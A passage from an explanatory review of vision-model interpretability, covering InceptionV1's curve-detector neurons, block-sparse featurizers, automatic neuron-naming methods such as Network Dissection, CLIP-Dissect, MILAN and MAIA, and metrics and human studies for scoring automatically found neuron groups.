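$$\left(\frac{1-\cos(50^\circ\,\omega)}{\omega^2}\right)^2,$$

which gives the shares in the last row. They are quite close to those of the raw response, although this tuning curve is only a rough guess at the real ones. The higher components are therefore real, but they are about what one would expect from the narrow tuning curves that people had already measured. They aren't separate evidence for a hidden code, or for one object instead of ten detectors.

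### The neurons that repeat every 180 degrees

Some families of curve-detecting neurons have been observed to repeat every 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues think this is because these neurons read from the second component, which is the same for a curve and its upside-down version. Fel, Kowal and Byun repeat this explanation in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a post for general readers.

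The observation is doubtful. The paper attributes it to the article on equivariance, and the post attributes it to the catalogue. The article says that some families repeat after 180 degrees, but it gives symmetry as the reason, and its diagram includes edge and line detectors in that group but not curve detectors. A line detector repeats every half turn because a line does, which doesn't require a curve manifold. Gorton's crosscoder showed the same difference between lines and curves.

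The explanation would better fit the curve neurons with "echoes" in conv2d2 and mixed3a, since they do respond to opposite curves. One could test this by removing the second component from an early layer's activity and checking whether the echoes in the next layer disappear. Fel and colleagues report no such test.

### Are the neurons fragments of something larger?

The paper claims more broadly that neurons and autoencoder directions both give a fractured view of one curve manifold, and that the large number of directions is an artefact of the autoencoder, not a property of the network. This is convincing for autoencoder directions. Their number changes with the autoencoder's settings, and an appendix generalises the argument about approximating a circle. It shows that when each active direction is penalised, covering a curved shape with many local directions incurs a smaller penalty than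 representing it in full.

Neurons are different because they come from training the network rather than from an analysis method. InceptionV1 has ten curve neurons in mixed3b, and the next layer receives their separate responses, whatever a researcher later fits to them. *Curve Circuits* could build working curve neurons by hand because the computation happens at the level of individual neurons. Olah and colleagues found that curve neurons in one layer excite those for the same orientation in the next layer and inhibit those for the opposite orientation. Treating the family as one object still leaves these connections to be explained.

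A loop also doesn't seem to count against the neurons, because ten smoothly changing responses always trace a closed path when the curve returns to its starting angle. The idea of a manifold wasn't entirely new in 2026 either, since Gorton had already mentioned evidence for one among the curve features.

Training on activations, without any list of families, put the whole range of orientations into one block. This result is new, and it supports the decision to group the curve neurons together. But a block of 16 directions is large enough to represent ten neurons separately, so a block that covers the family needn't be simpler than a list of its members. The first three Fourier components alone take up six dimensions. The drawings also varied only in orientation, while real curves differ in radius too, so the complete shape may be a surface and the loop one slice through it.

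Activity at every orientation also doesn't show that the block detects only curves. Neuron 3b:379 was checked by blind labelling of photographs, but Fel and colleagues report nothing similar. They describe their evidence from InceptionV1 and DINOv3 as purely statistical. Their causal tests use SDXL, an image generator, where moving the activity within one block changes the shape of a generated pretzel. A similar test for curves would move the activity along the loop and check whether the curve neurons of mixed4a respond as if the image had rotated.

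Nick Cammarata, who led the 2020 study of curve detectors, is also an author of this paper, so the new account is partly a revision of his own work rather than an independent check. It doesn't affect the 2020 evidence that individual neurons respond to curves, but it changes the meaning of the family's size and gaps. If orientation is continuous, ten is just the number of neurons that happen to sample it, and a gap is a range of angles with few neurons, where the layer's combined activity can still represent a curve. In that case, if a program returns 30 curve directions, the extra 20 are neither new detectors nor mistakes.

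Whether neurons, directions or subspaces are the right unit may depend on the question. Tracing how one layer computes the next requires the neurons and their weights. For listing what a layer represents, a block avoids splitting a continuous family into an arbitrary number of features, while directions are a reasonable choice for features that don't vary continuously. Goodfire, the company behind the paper, calls the evidence for curved structure in networks "abundant and undeniable", citing examples such as loops for the days of the week. The paper is more cautious, presenting blocks as one possible unit and predicting that language and video will need others.

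### Follow-up work since June 2026

The most useful outside test so far is *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026). It checks whether one feature reliably ends up in one block, using similar artificial data rather than repeating the curve experiment. On average, the best-matching block rebuilt 77% of a feature's variance, compared with 36% for an autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's directions after training raised its score to as much as 65%, so much of the advantage came from the grouping. When some features tended to occur together, the autoencoder's best grouped score fell to 59%, while blocks stayed at 77%.

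They then trained the method ten times from different random starting points. Lines, spheres, helices and tori nearly always had a block of their own, but other shapes sometimes split between two blocks, each covering different dimensions, so neither block contained the whole shape. Shapes still split even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. With twice as many active blocks as the data required, every feature split.

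A new selection rule reduced the problem, raising the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. When two blocks overlap too much, the rule allows only the stronger one to be active. If this keeps happening, the block that has been stronger more often takes over permanently.

The opposite error also occurred, with up to three separate line features sharing one three-dimensional block. A block of 16 directions, like the one in the curve result, has room for several unrelated features, and its response to every drawn curve wouldn't reveal them. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP. Most features there were spread over several blocks, and they had to disable quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

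Other responses mostly build on the method or comment on it. The robot study compares blocks with single directions in models that turn images and instructions into movements. In an online discussion of *Structuring Sparsity*, one commenter called the method a clean implementation of a lossy approach and argued for reading manifolds directly from a network's weights. Neither the study nor the comment retests the curve result. Repeating the experiment would involve training on InceptionV1 from several starting points and counting how many blocks respond to drawn curves each time. Photographs that activate the curve block could then show what else it detects.

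## Naming detectors automatically

Whether a search returns neurons, directions or blocks, someone still has to work out what each one detects. In most of the work described so far, a person did this by looking at images. Programs that do this existed before the hand-made catalogue, and when Olah and colleagues compared their own labels for mixed3b with those from one such program, Network Dissection, the labels often differed.

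### Matching activation maps to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treat each neuron as a tool for outlining things in pictures and check what it outlines best. To do this, they assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

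For neuron $k$, the program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. It enlarges the activation map to the size of the image and marks every pixel above that level, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

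This is the Jaccard similarity again, now between a neuron and a label. The neuron takes the name of its best-scoring label and counts as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose that a neuron responds to whiskers that point left. In a photograph of a cat, it marks 60 pixels, and 50 of them lie within the 1,000 pixels labelled "cat". The two regions together cover 1,010 pixels, so the score for "cat" is 50/1,010, or 0.05, which is just enough. A second photograph, of a cat that faces the other way, doesn't excite the neuron but adds another 1,000 "cat" pixels to the total, so the score drops to 0.025. A label for left-pointing whiskers that covered 80 pixels, including the same 50, would score 50/90, or 0.56.

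The threshold also limits the scores. Since a neuron marks only 0.5% of positions, a concept that covers 5% of the pixels can't score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel is correct. This weakens one objection in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), that unit activations match the labelled regions only to 30%. It is harder to answer the paper's other objection, that overlap doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron for that concept or what would happen if someone removed the neuron.

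Bau and colleagues also used the names to test whether single neurons are more likely than other directions to be detectors. They replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet with 256 random perpendicular directions. This kept all the information in the layer, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Neurons are therefore much better candidates for detectors than random directions. The experiment doesn't show how neurons compare with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder.

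### The disagreement over mixed3b

In mixed3b, Olah and colleagues saw many neurons whose dataset examples suggested familiar types, such as curve, divot, boundary and eye detectors. Network Dissection had weakly matched these neurons to other concepts, often objects that such an early layer is unlikely to detect. Its best match for neuron 372 was "cat", but the researchers said the neuron appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. They gave no count of such cases, so we can't calculate an error rate from their remark.

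One cause is the list of labels. None of Broden's six categories is for shapes or boundaries, so it has no correct name for a curve detector. When Bau and colleagues merged labels from different datasets, they also dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top". Even if someone had outlined every whisker in the collection, the labels would not have recorded each whisker's direction. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron scores badly when its concept is missing from Broden. In one of their examples, the program labeled an AlexNet neuron "crosswalk", though people had described it as detecting horizontal lines.

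The wrong name is so often an object because certain things tend to appear together in the images. Whiskers are part of cats, so a neuron that marks whiskers also marks pixels labelled "cat". If no better label is available, the neuron can be named "cat" even when the overlap is small.

Relying on strong activations makes this worse. The curve neuron 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases, so a threshold at 0.5% would keep fewer than one in twenty of its responses. Many of its strongest responses are to clocks. Because the scores are weak, dropping names below the 0.04 cut-off will leave some of these neurons unnamed instead of misnamed.

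### Choosing a word with CLIP

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names neurons without using labelled pixels. It uses the image-text model CLIP to measure how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image, and averages the neuron's activation map into one number per image. It then looks for the word that best fits the images that excite the neuron.

How it measures the fit matters a great deal. With plain cosine similarity between the neuron's activations and CLIP's scores, the program named only 16% of the output neurons of a ResNet-50 correctly when it had to choose among the 1,000 class names. A better score starts from the set $B$ of images that excite the neuron most:

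$$s(t)=\sum_{x\in B}\log p(t\mid x)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

Here $p(t\mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$, and $p(t)$ estimates how well the word fits the top images of neurons in general. The second term penalises words that fit almost anything. The final version uses 100 images and gives slightly less weight to each successive one. It named 95% of the output neurons correctly.

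Detectors in early layers are harder to name. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, the program chose "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" for one that probably detects blue. The people who described the second neuron made the same mistake. Another neuron responds to white backgrounds, which the program missed.

A made-up example shows how "zebra" can beat "stripes". Suppose that CLIP gives "zebra" a probability of 0.6 and "stripes" 0.2 for a picture of a zebra, and 0.01 and 0.3 for a picture of a striped shirt. If the top images are four zebras and one shirt, and we ignore the second term, the products of the probabilities are

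$$0.6^4\times 0.01\approx 0.0013\quad\text{for "zebra"},\qquad 0.2^4\times 0.3\approx 0.0005\quad\text{for "stripes"}.$$

The method picks the wrong word, even though that word hardly fits the shirt. With three zebras and two shirts, it would pick "stripes" by a wide margin. The name can therefore depend on how many zebras are in the image collection.

Oikarinen and Weng say the main limitation of their method, compared with earlier ones, is that it loses spatial information. Averaging the activation map discards the evidence that, for example, a curve neuron fired along the rim of a clock and not on its hands. But their program labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

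### Writing a description

A single word poorly describes a neuron that detects, say, the upper edges of horizontal objects. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that describes neurons in phrases. To train it, the researchers showed people the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with the active regions highlighted. Three people described each neuron in a sentence.

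MILAN learned from these sentences how likely a person is to write description $d$ for a set of highlighted regions $E$, and how likely people are to write $d$ for any neuron. It then picks the description with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d),\qquad \lambda=0.2 .$$

Suppose a person would write "animals" with probability 0.10 and "dog noses" with probability 0.06 for the regions. If the general probabilities of these phrases are 0.05 and 0.0005, their scores are −1.70 and −1.29, so the more specific phrase, "dog noses", has the higher score.

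MILAN can express position, as in "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which Network Dissection cannot. But it doesn't always find the right property. In a random selection of its results, a person had described one neuron as "curvatures of different objects", but MILAN's description did not mention curves. For another neuron, a person wrote about circles and rounded edges, and MILAN's description included neither.

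Imprecise names can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on a set of images, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on images with random class names. They used MILAN to find neurons whose descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". Removing 13 of these neurons raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, from 58.8%, while a similar procedure that considered all neurons raised it by less than one point. They had used the misleading images to decide when to stop removing neurons, and without doing so the gain was 3.1 points. This at least shows that the neurons chosen by name had the expected effect on the network, which overlap scores cannot show.

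### Letting a model run experiments

All three programs work from a fixed set of images, which may not include the ones needed to test a guess. To check whether a neuron detects whiskers instead of cats, for example, one might need a picture of a cat without whiskers. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, which was built to run such tests. It uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write short Python programs that run experiments on a neuron.

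MAIA often begins with the 15 photographs that activate the neuron most. It can then generate new images from text or edit existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse, and measure how the neuron's response changes. After each experiment it revises its hypothesis, and it ends with a description and a short label. To limit confirmation bias, MAIA can use a new instance of GPT-4V, which is not shown the earlier experiments, to describe the highlighted regions.

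The main test covered 100 neurons in each of three networks. Human experts described a random quarter of them with the same tools. For every description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should excite the neuron and seven that should not. Another copy of GPT-4 matched the descriptions to the prompts, and the researchers measured how strongly the neuron responded to the resulting images. MAIA did better than MILAN in all three networks and often did about as well as the experts.

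Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled neurons from early and late layers, and their headline averages combine them, so an average can be good even if results on simple shapes are poor. They also built 85 artificial neurons with known functions, such as detecting stripes, or detecting a dog only when there is a leash. But these neurons relied on a program that finds objects described in words, so they could detect only simple concepts that such a program can find. The researchers warn that MAIA still needs human steering, because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples.

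### Early and late layers

People's ratings of automatic names vary by layer. Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 top images for each neuron of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a name described most of them. They counted only neurons for which people had already accepted a human-written description. Oikarinen and Weng asked three people to rate each name from 1 to 5 against ten top images, for up to 200 random neurons per layer. The table shows their results for a ResNet-50. The rows run from the earliest to the latest layer tested, but the same row doesn't correspond to the same depth in both networks.

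| Layer in order | Network Dissection's names accepted | People's names accepted | CLIP-Dissect's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 82% | 3.90 |
| 2 | 56% | 76% | 3.48 |
| 3 | 54% | 83% | 3.41 |
| 4 | 59% | 82% | 3.38 |
| 5 | 71% | 91% | 3.50 |

Network Dissection did worst in the first layer, where Bau and colleagues say Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the neurons. CLIP-Dissect did best there. Its vocabulary is much larger, and many first-layer neurons seem to detect colours, which have common names.

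This doesn't help much with curve detectors, which are not in the first layer. High-low frequency detectors, listed near them in the catalogue, appear about 30% of the way through several networks, which in a ResNet-50 would be around the third row. CLIP-Dissect's ratings there are 3.41, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words. In a smaller test, two evaluators considered about 55% of the names in that layer a good match, the lowest of the five layers. They agreed with each other on only 68% of the neurons they judged.

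The comparison between MILAN and people has no such breakdown. Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts, on four classifiers that MILAN hadn't been trained on. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human descriptions, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. A later captioning system, *DeViL* (2023), did slightly better than MILAN on the same descriptions, averaging 0.382 to MILAN's 0.362.

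Human descriptions of the same neurons scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against one another. This doesn't show that MILAN describes neurons better than people do. Its phrases average 2.7 words, compared with about 4.5 for people, and a short, conventional phrase may resemble three different descriptions more than they resemble each other. The researchers present the comparison mainly as a sanity check.

### Which tests can detect a wrong name?

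Most of these ratings share a weakness, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, have shown. Let $A$ be the set of images that activate a neuron and $C$ the set that shows the concept in its name. They define

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

In their example, a neuron detects pets, and the six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

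| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog". Asking people whether a name fits the top images measures only recall, because nobody checks the images that leave the neuron inactive. If all of neuron 372's top images contain cats, "cat" gets a perfect score, even if the neuron doesn't respond to any cat that faces the other way.

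Oikarinen and colleagues checked other scoring methods for the same faults by damaging each neuron's best-fitting concept labels. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random positive labels until their number doubled, which makes the concept too broad. A scoring method passes if the damage lowers the score by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on real neurons from vision and language models, and on idealised ones.

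Only five of 18 methods passed both tests: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under a precision-recall curve). Recall never detected the extra labels. Correlation detected them for almost all real neurons when the images were a random sample, but for only 60% when half the sample were top images.

Most failures involved neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron fires on one image in a thousand, adding labels to another one in a thousand barely changes the result of a method that mostly counts inactive images. Curve detectors also rarely respond strongly, so the choice of method should matter for them.

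Tests with generated images have the opposite fault, as they can miss that a name is too narrow. If a neuron detects pets and its name is "dog", a program will generate pictures of dogs, which all excite the neuron, and neutral pictures of buses and flowers, which don't. The test doesn't include cats, so it misses that they excite the neuron too. Oikarinen and colleagues classify MAIA's evaluation as this kind of test, so its descriptions may have been too narrow despite the good results. They put the human ratings of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect in the recall group, although two of them had run the CLIP-Dissect ratings.

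They also compared the scoring methods on neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer. Correlation was best at giving correct names higher scores than incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. Network Dissection's IoU score passes both sanity checks, so it was not the reason for the strange names in mixed3b, where the method could only pick the best of the labels it had.

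### Have the names for curve detectors improved?

Recent systems address some of these problems. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of how to have people evaluate names, describes one method that splits a neuron's range of activation into five parts and explains each separately. This could show the difference between strong responses to clocks and weaker ones to other curves. Another method describes polysemantic neurons by weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". A sum of this kind would describe neuron 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars, better than "cat" or "car" alone.

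Researchers have also kept developing agents like MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes one that builds on MAIA's code but uses the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) still uses a version of MAIA to label visual concepts, including directions from sparse autoencoders. The agent has 25 rounds and instructions to prefer experiments with one to three prompts or edits, so small samples may still be a problem. It can look at top images, generate images and edit them, but it has no tool for drawing a curve at a chosen angle.

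Researchers now also study how to evaluate such agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses an agent that states three to five hypotheses in each round before choosing its next experiments. Considering several hypotheses at once might reduce confirmation bias. However, this agent explains parts of circuits with tools made for language models, so its performance isn't evidence of how well such agents explain neurons that detect shapes.

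Other work from 2026 gives little reason to expect better names for curves. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine descriptions over several rounds. Its additional examples come from the ends of two networks and have names such as "cocker spaniel" and "wooden spoon". It scores its descriptions with CoSy, a benchmark that relies on generated images and a measure that failed the missing-labels test. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model explains directions from written captions of image patches, each with an activation score. One caption describes a patch of grass as lush and vibrant. The explanation could include a curve's angle only if a caption mentioned it.

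There appears to be no published test of whether any of these programs names InceptionV1's curve detectors correctly. The most direct evidence is therefore still the disagreement that Olah and colleagues reported in 2020, which concerns the oldest of the programs.

Mathematical descriptions may also suit these detectors better than names in words. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which applies automated description to neurons in monkeys, notes that compact mathematical descriptions have long worked well for early visual areas. A curve detector could be described by a preferred angle and a range of radii, and drawn curves would test that description directly.

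For example, suppose that a neuron responds to curves within 45 degrees of its preferred angle, and that a program tests it with drawings at every angle. The name "curve" has perfect recall, but its IoU is only 90/360, or 0.25. A name with the right range of angles would score 1, and even the name of the neighbouring detector, which is wrong by 36 degrees, would score 0.43.

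## Scoring agreement between automatic and manual results

The catalogue's neuron families have been available as JSON files since 2020, but nobody seems to have published a score comparing automatic clusters with them. The closest results are small counts, such as the four neurons of the car circuit that Rajaram and colleagues recovered, or the seven tuning properties that Dey and colleagues looked for. A score would be easy to calculate, but choosing a good measure is harder because the same result can look excellent on one and poor on another.

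### Precision, recall and chance

Suppose a program returns a cluster of twelve neurons in mixed3b, and seven of them are among the layer's ten curve detectors. (The result is invented.) Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the family, and recall is the share of the family that the cluster contains:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{7}{12}\approx 0.58,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{7}{10}=0.70 .$$

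Twelve neurons picked at random from the layer's 480 would include 0.25 curve detectors on average (12 × 10/480). The probability of getting seven or more is about 1 in 12 billion, so chance clearly doesn't explain the program's result.

The program may have found only that some neurons respond to curved things. If the ten curve detectors are among the 30 curve-related neurons that Voss and colleagues counted in mixed3b, a program that identified the 30 but couldn't distinguish curve detectors from spiral detectors would put an average of four of the ten in a cluster of twelve. It would put seven or more there about 2.4% of the time. Seven is still a good result against this baseline, but no longer astonishing. The comparison with the 30 is also more informative, since it tests whether the program can separate curve detectors from the neurons most similar to them.

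Choosing which cluster to score can also make agreement look better than it is. If a program divides the whole layer into 40 groups of twelve, anyone looking for the curve family will pick the group with the most curve detectors. Even if the groups were random, there would be a 68% chance that at least one contained two or more of the ten curve detectors. The average of 0.25 per group is therefore too low a baseline for the best group. A better baseline comes from shuffling the neurons among groups of the same sizes many times and recording the best group each time.

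### What happens when a program splits the family

People often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1-score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

The cluster of twelve scores 0.64. Suppose a second program sorts the curve detectors by orientation and returns them as five pairs, with no other neurons included. NeuroCartography's second pass split the family in roughly this way. The table gives the score of the best group from each of several hypothetical results.

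| Result | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of twelve with seven curve detectors | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Five pairs of curve detectors | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Ten groups of one curve detector each | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| One group of 20 with five curve detectors | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All 480 neurons in one group | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The five pairs contain no mistakes apart from the split, yet their F1-score is 0.33, about half that of the mixed group. A group of 20 in which three quarters of the neurons don't belong also scores 0.33, so someone who sees only the F1-score can't tell the two results apart. Precision and recall should therefore appear separately, along with the number of groups the family is split across.

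### Comparing whole groupings

Because the catalogue has many families, a single score for an entire layer may be useful. The Rand index is the share of all neuron pairs on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the two neurons in the same group or both put them in different groups.

The unadjusted Rand index is nearly useless here. Suppose the reference has just two groups, the ten curve detectors and the other 470 neurons. A program that finds nothing and puts all 480 neurons in one group agrees with the reference on 96% of pairs. Separating the cluster of twelve from the remaining 468 neurons raises agreement to only 97%.

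The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. Let $A$ be the number of pairs that both groupings put together, $E$ the value of $A$ expected if the groups kept their sizes but the neurons were in random places, and $M$ the average of the two groupings' own totals of pairs put together. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{A-E}{M-E},$$

which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The program that finds nothing now scores 0. For the cluster of twelve,

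$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{107{,}914-104{,}874}{109{,}802-104{,}874}\approx 0.62 .$$

Splitting the ten curve detectors into five groups of two, with the other 470 neurons in one group, scores 0.996. The score is high because the 470 neurons form 110,215 pairs among themselves, while the curve detectors form only 45. The index therefore depends mostly on keeping the 470 neurons together, and splitting up the curve detectors barely lowers it.

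With a different reference, the same mistake lowers the score a great deal. If a layer consists of 48 families of ten and a program splits each family into five pairs, then $A$ is 240, $E$ is 4.5 and $M$ is 1,200, which gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.20.

The catalogue includes neurons in mixed3b that have no neat description. If the reference groups these as "other", a program scores higher by grouping them too, although they have nothing in common. A fair score would exclude them and be reported with the number excluded.

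### Scoring directions

A sparse autoencoder returns directions instead of groups of neurons, so a researcher has to decide when a direction counts as a match for a catalogued neuron. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If $u$ is a single neuron, its cosine with $v$ is that neuron's weight in $v$ divided by the length of $v$. Some similarity is expected by chance. The autoencoder that Gorton trained on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b learned 768 directions over 96 neurons. Among 768 random directions in a 96-dimensional space, the closest to a given neuron would typically have a cosine of about 0.3, so a best match of 0.3 isn't evidence of agreement.

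*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) counts two directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This threshold would be rather loose for curve detectors. A direction halfway between two neurons has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for both. One-to-one matching prevents this by using each direction at most once and choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched features hardly changed. But they were comparing two large sets of directions from a language model, and double counting seems more likely when the reference is ten neurons with similar functions.

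Cosine similarity compares the weights of two directions, which can differ even when the directions behave the same way. For example, if two neurons always fired together with equal strength, a direction that used only the first would respond identically to every image as a direction that used only the second, but the cosine similarity between the two directions would be 0.

Tuning curves avoid this problem. An experimenter shows the same drawn curves to both candidates, records the responses $r_i(\theta)$ and $r_j(\theta)$ at each orientation $\theta$, and correlates them. The same measurements can yield two scores:

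$$S_{\text{same}}=\mathrm{corr}_\theta\big(r_i(\theta),\,r_j(\theta)\big),\qquad S_{\text{family}}=\max_\delta\ \mathrm{corr}_\theta\big(r_i(\theta),\,r_j(\theta+\delta)\big).$$

$S_{\text{same}}$ is high only if both detectors respond to the same curve, while $S_{\text{family}}$ is also high if one is a rotated version of the other. A program that split the family of curve detectors by orientation would have low recall, but $S_{\text{family}}$ could still show that the pieces belong together. The drawings should also include straight lines and angles, since a line detector has a smooth tuning curve too.

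A simpler rule is to compare only the preferred orientations, but its result depends on the tolerance. If a curve direction matches when its peak is within 5 degrees of the peak of one of the ten neurons, the matching ranges cover up to 100 of the 360 degrees, so a direction with a random orientation has up to a 28% chance of matching. With a tolerance of 18 degrees and ten evenly spaced neurons, every curve direction would match. Directions that fall in the gaps between the neurons' peaks need to be counted separately.

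### How people judged NeuroCartography's groups

The largest test of automatic groups from InceptionV1 had people judge the groups instead of comparing them with a reference list. Park and colleagues recruited 244 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each question showed example image patches for six neurons. In most questions, five neurons came from one cluster and the sixth was an intruder from elsewhere in the network. In the rest, all six were chosen at random.

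The workers knew that each question contained either random patches or a cluster of three to five related neurons. They selected the patches that belonged together, if any, and wrote a short label for the group. Keeping the number of intruders secret makes this a better test than asking for the odd one out, because people who know that exactly one item is wrong can pick the least similar one even if the other five have little in common. In this test, the workers could also reject real members of the cluster or say that there was no cluster.

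Of the 99 sets of neurons, about 43% came from NeuroCartography, 43% came from clusters picked by hand, and 14% were random. Park and colleagues divided the sets among nine questionnaires of eleven questions. Each questionnaire took seven minutes on average and paid one dollar. They collected 3,374 judgements, or about 34 per set. They also report an average of 42 workers per questionnaire, which would make about 4,160 judgements, and don't explain the difference.

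| Measure | Picked by hand | NeuroCartography | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders wrongly accepted | 6.1% ± 1.2 | 11.8% ± 1.7 | 30.6% ± 3.1 (random sets) |
| Area under the curve | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| Similarity of labels | 0.59 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.30 (labels from different sets) |

To calculate the area under the curve, Park and colleagues scored each neuron by the share of workers who included it in the group. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen cluster member scores higher than a randomly chosen intruder. They compared the labels using a language model that turns sentences into vectors, so that "dots" and "round objects" count as similar even though they share no words.

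The automatic groups were clearly better than chance on all three measures. But workers accepted intruders in them almost twice as often as in the hand-picked groups, and the margins of error don't overlap. Labels for the automatic groups improved on the baseline by about 72% as much as labels for the hand-picked groups did. The random sets are perhaps the most useful part of the study, because workers accepted nearly a third of the neurons even in these groups, which had no pattern. Without such a control, researchers could easily mistake this tendency for coherence.

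The design probably made the task easier because the intruder could come from any layer, and a patch with a dog's face is easy to spot among patches that show simple curves. An intruder from a neighbouring family in the same layer would be harder to find. The area under the curve also leaves out workers who saw no cluster, so a group could still score well if most workers found it meaningless but a few agreed about its members.

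### Why the study measures coherence

Park and colleagues treated the program's clusters as the correct answers and counted how often people reproduced them. They explain that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which people supply the correct answers and any errors are the program's. The hand-picked groups show how well people can do on clear groups. Nobody counted how many members an automatic group shared with a hand-picked one, so the 11.8% and the 0.91 don't measure how well the program recovered the hand-picked groups.

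Coherence and precision can differ widely. If the five extra neurons in the invented cluster of twelve detect circles and spirals, workers might accept any five of the twelve as a group and label it "curves". The cluster would then be highly coherent, but its precision would be only 0.58.

The five pairs would probably look even more coherent, but each has a recall of 0.20. This study would have excluded them, because every question about a cluster required five of its members. A program could therefore improve its result by splitting families into pieces that were either very clean or too small to test.

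### Predicting human judgements by program

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to predict their results automatically. They have done this for single neurons, using data that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The data cover 767 units from nine vision models and cost at least $12,000 to collect. In each task, people saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images activates it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

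*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaces the person with LPIPS, an image-similarity measure that compares how an older classifier such as AlexNet processes two images. The program chooses whichever new image is more similar to one of the nine strongly activating ones. It predicted people's choices for a ResNet-50 with an area under the curve of up to 0.71 in the two earlier layers tested, but agreement was weaker in the later layers.

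One proposed index for searching networks is the average similarity among the five images that activate a direction most. Directions found by clustering activation vectors scored higher than single neurons. But the same gap appeared in untrained networks, which have random weights and haven't learned any detectors, so some of the apparent coherence must come from the images and the architecture.

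The prediction improved considerably with a better similarity measure. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used DreamSim, which combines several modern vision models and was adjusted to match people's judgements of similar images. Let $s^{+}(q)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to the nine strongly activating images, and $s^{-}(q)$ its average similarity to the nine weakly activating ones. If $q^{+}$ is the correct choice and $q^{-}$ the wrong one, the predicted probability of a correct answer is

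$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s^{+}(q^{+})-s^{-}(q^{+}))-(s^{+}(q^{-})-s^{-}(q^{-}))\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in NeuroCartography's embedding. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks.

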